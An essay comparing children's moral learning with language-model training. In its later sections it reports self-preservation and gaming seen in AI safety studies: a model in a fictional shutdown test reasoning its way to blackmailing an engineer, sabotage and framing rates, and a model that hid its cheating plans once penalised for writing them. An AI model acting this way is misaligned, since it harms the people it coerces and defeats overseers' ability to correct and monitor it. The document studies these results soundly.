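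The American psychologist Elliot Turiel argued from the 1970s onwards that children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Adults forbid both hitting and calling a teacher by her first name. When researchers ask children to imagine a school without these rules, the children usually say that using the first name would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. If they took "wrong" to mean only "forbidden", they would say both were acceptable.

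In 1981, Judith Smetana found the distinction in preschool children, the youngest about two and a half. They judged acts such as hitting more serious than acts such as not sitting on the rug at story time, and were more likely to say that hitting would be wrong even without a rule or at another school. Smetana's questions about rules and other schools work like contrast pairs, because they remove the prohibition and leave the harm in place.

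This is good evidence that "wrong" means more than "prohibited" to a child of three or four, but it doesn't show that children make the distinction without feedback. A child who hits someone sees the other child cry, and the adult will probably point this out, whereas a child who wanders off at story time hears only about the rule. The distinction is also less sharp than it first seemed. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found that adults were more willing to accept some harmful acts, such as whipping a drunken sailor, if an authority permitted them.

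By middle childhood, children openly approve of some disobedience. Gingo (2012), in *The Coordination of Social Contextual Features*, interviewed 120 children aged 8, 10 and 12 about stories in which a child defies a parent's or teacher's order and then lies about it. Their approval depended on what the order was about and who gave it, and they systematically accepted both the defiance and the lie for certain kinds of act.

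So a child can use one word for too many things while still seeing differences among them. Likewise, Rescorla's toddlers may not have thought that everything they called "bad" was bad in the same way.

### Inferring how far a rule extends

The philosopher Shaun Nichols applies the size principle, described earlier for words such as "dalmatian", to moral rules. Suppose a girl's parents scold her for leaving her toys on the stairs. The rule might cover only toys she leaves there, or any toys she fails to pick up, including her brother's. If there are 10 ways to break the narrow rule and 20 ways to break the wide one, each scolding about her own toys favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and five favour it by 32 to 1. A single scolding for walking past her brother's toys would eliminate the narrow rule.

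Nichols argues that this is how people come to think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Adults mostly correct children for what they have done, so a sensible learner concludes that the rules are about what people do, not what they allow. In experiments with invented rules, adults inferred a narrow or a wide rule depending on which violations they saw. In 2023 Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir reported similar results about who a rule applies to. After seeing violations by members of only one group, seven- and eight-year-olds tended to limit the rule to that group if the evidence supported this, but five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everyone.

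On this account, children should learn "lie" faster than they do. Many still call mistakes lies at age seven. Suppose a third of the false statements a child hears are deliberate, and adults use "lie" only for those. Each use then favours "deliberate falsehood" over "falsehood" by 3 to 1, so five uses favour it by 243 to 1.

Loose talk by adults could explain part of the delay. Children may also be slow because they can't favour a hypothesis that depends on a feature they have trouble tracking. Vendetti, Kamawar and Andrews (2019), in *Theory of Mind and Preschoolers' Understanding of Misdeed and Politeness Lies*, tested 99 four- and five-year-olds and found that those who better understood that other people can hold false beliefs were also better at telling lies from truths. Children usually come to understand false beliefs at around four, so giving a three-year-old more examples of lies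 might not help much.

Language models probably don't have this difficulty. Probes by Farquhar and colleagues detected a character's opinion, so the model represented what someone else thought. If a model still calls mistakes lies, its training examples are a more likely cause than an inability to represent belief.

### How the two learners differ

| | A child learning "lie" or "kind" | A language model |
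|---|---|---|
| Access to what the word describes | sees the broken vase, and sometimes gets lied to | mostly reads about such events |
| Acting and seeing the results | tells a lie and finds that people stop trusting her | can act during later training, but mainly learns from a score |
| Working out what a speaker means | usually knows the speaker and can see the situation | has to infer it from text by strangers |
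| Amount of language | tens of millions of words in childhood | trillions of words |
| Effect of correction | may change a word, a judgment or a motive | changes whatever makes the preferred response more likely |

A model has the advantage of more data. A child might never hear about a gruff benefactor, while a model has read about thousands of them, along with people's arguments over whether they were kind.

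A correction usually gives a model less information than it gives a child. An adult can light a candle to show a child what it is for, and the nearest moral equivalent is probably seeing someone discover that they were lied to. Stories can describe this, and models read plenty of them, but the label in a preference pair records only which response was better. A child being corrected can also see what the parent is looking at and whether the parent is angry or worried.

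Models can infer some of this, as the insecure-code experiments of Betley and colleagues suggest. Such inferences are useful, but they can be wrong. A model rewarded for refusing might infer that it should care about people's safety, or that it should protect its developer from bad publicity.

### Understanding a concept and acting on it

Correction can target a child's word, judgment or motive, and any of these can be wrong when the others are right. Children in two studies needed more help with the word "lie" than with their morals. In Wimmer's study, they used it for honest mistakes but didn't blame the speakers. In an Estonian study, *Laste arusaamised valetamisest*, 95 children aged four to seven called jokes lies but rated them less harshly than real lies.

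The four-year-olds tested by Vendetti and colleagues had the opposite problem. They identified lies and truths better than chance, but they didn't judge liars more harshly than truth-tellers or assign them more punishment. Five-year-olds did both. The stories may have made this harder, because the truth-tellers had also done something wrong or said something hurtful. A four-year-old who gives a bad mark to a girl who admits breaking a vase may be judging her for breaking it.

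Children can also get both the word and the judgment right and still lie. In *Children's conceptual knowledge of lying and its relation to their actual behaviors*, most children between three and seven understood what lying was and that they ought to tell the truth, but many of them went on to lie. The study was about child witnesses, whom some courts test on the difference between truth and lies before accepting their testimony. Asking the children to promise to tell the truth reduced lying. A promise doesn't teach a child what a lie is, so it must have worked in some other way.

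Something similar happens in language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reasoning from a test with a fictional scenario, in which the model was about to be shut down and had discovered an engineer's affair. The model wrote that using the information as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical gray area and decided that its goal was more important. It used the right word and its judgment was at least partly right, so more examples of what counts as blackmail would have done little to help it.

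A model can understand a concept and still misapply it, or apply it correctly and still do the wrong thing. Contrast pairs and ties are suited to correcting a model that confuses courtesy with kindness. A model that recognises unkindness but acts unkindly anyway has a different fault, and testing only a model's conduct won't show which fault it has.

### Training on reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have. The earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than judgment in particular situations, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios that caring for someone can include telling them something hard to hear, though not harshly. An explanation like this directly addresses the difference between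 kindness and pleasantness, which a list of approved replies might never do.

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments on whether training on reasons works better than training on good behaviour alone. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The original model did so in 22% of cases on average. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples.

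| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| similar situations in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| similar situations in which it behaves well and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| more examples with discussion of values | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

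In the second and third rows the model never takes the bad option, so the difference must come from something other than the choice itself. The result was similar when the researchers gave the data sets the same number of examples. The last row is the most impressive, because in those examples the model only advises a user who has a dilemma, yet the training carried over to the model's own conduct. The model trained on those examples also did better than the others on a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on situations like those in the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

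However, the experiments didn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. To get examples with discussion of values, the researchers told the model that wrote them to be honest, open or respectful of rules, then deleted the instruction before training. The instruction could have changed the tone and care of the examples as well as the reasons. For the advice examples, a model also rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than no training, although the unrewritten replies presumably gave reasons too. The quality of the reasons seems to matter a great deal, or else the rewriting changed something other than the reasons.

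A cleaner test would use contrast pairs, two versions of a reply in which the model makes the same choice, with the same length and tone. One version would give the reason that makes the choice right, and the other would give a true but irrelevant reason. If only the relevant reasons helped, that would be strong evidence that the model learned from the explanation.

In a related experiment reported in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. Covert misbehaviour by the o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. They compared the model only with itself before training, so the result doesn't show how much training on good behaviour without the principles would have achieved. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which accounts for some of the improvement.

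### What the model had learned from chats

Some of Kutasov and colleagues' other results suggest that the model had tied good conduct to incidental features of its training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used conversations without software tools, and the model behaved well in chats but worse when it could act through tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations and making the instructions more varied sped up improvement on the misconduct tests, even though the tools were no use for the requests. Varying a feature in this way shows a learner that the feature doesn't matter.

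Misconduct was also more common when the AI in the scenario was called something other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. This fits the idea that models learn which traits go together in a character. Training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories didn't resemble the tests.

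The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in experiments on a smaller model, the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they weren't just reciting it. But the models answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. It is similar to the gap in a child who can explain why lying is wrong but still lies.

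Kutasov and colleagues believe that explanations and examples work best together, as they did in Banigan and Mervis's word-learning experiment. But explanation alone did nothing for the two-year-olds in that experiment, whereas documents and stories did help the models. A model has already read about blackmail and its victims, so the explanation can build on knowledge that a two-year-old doesn't have about candles.

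Older children may be a closer comparison. In Trum's account of her research, the psychologist Victoria Talwar says that giving children reasons for honesty helps them adopt it as their own value, and that pupils at a school with harsh punishments lied often and well. OpenAI researchers found something similar in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down. In both cases, punishment depended on getting caught, so hiding the behaviour prevented punishment just as stopping it would have.

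None of these experiments tested whether a model's concept of kindness or honesty had lost an incidental correlate. They measured behaviour, which can improve because the model gives more weight to a concept it already had. To test the concept, researchers could train one copy of a model on reasons and another on behaviour alone, then compare how they judge gruff people who help others and polite people who cheat them.

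### Raising a model

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that AI researchers should learn from people who raise children. Every generation has to raise intelligent, independent people who share its values but can also change or reject them. Caregivers do this by passing on what they value while giving children a protected place to experiment. A good carer treats the child's interests as her own, which Gopnik argues makes care different from a bargain between equals. She thinks that if truly autonomous machines ever exist, people will have to help them form their own goals.

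This proposal addresses the problem that existing labels can't determine how to judge new cases. A child who knows why her parents object to lying can work out how to judge a kind of deception they never mentioned. Gopnik also points out that people often don't know what they want, so a machine can't simply infer their goals from their behaviour.

Caregivers are helped by the fact that children depend on them, usually love them, and will live among people with needs and feelings like their own. Nobody knows how much moral development depends on these conditions. If it depends on them heavily, a developer could copy everything a good parent says to a child and get a very different result.

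Parents can also risk letting children reject their values, because one rebellious teenager has limited power and other adults can step in. A company may run many copies of one model, so the same mistaken value could affect all of its users at once. Gopnik wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model and described fully autonomous robots as far off. Models now act on their own through software tools, as in Anthropic's tests, so people have to decide sooner than she expected how much independence to allow them.

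Developers have some advantages over parents. They can train several copies of a model in different ways, compare them and discard the ones that turn out badly, which would be unethical with children. They can also examine a model's activations, though probes have limits.

Giving freedom gradually seems the easiest part of Gopnik's proposal to adopt. Parents let a child walk to school alone after seeing how she crosses the road, and developers could likewise give a model more authority as it builds up a good record. For this to work, the model has to behave the same way when there are no signs that anyone is checking. That is hard to find out, as it is with children.
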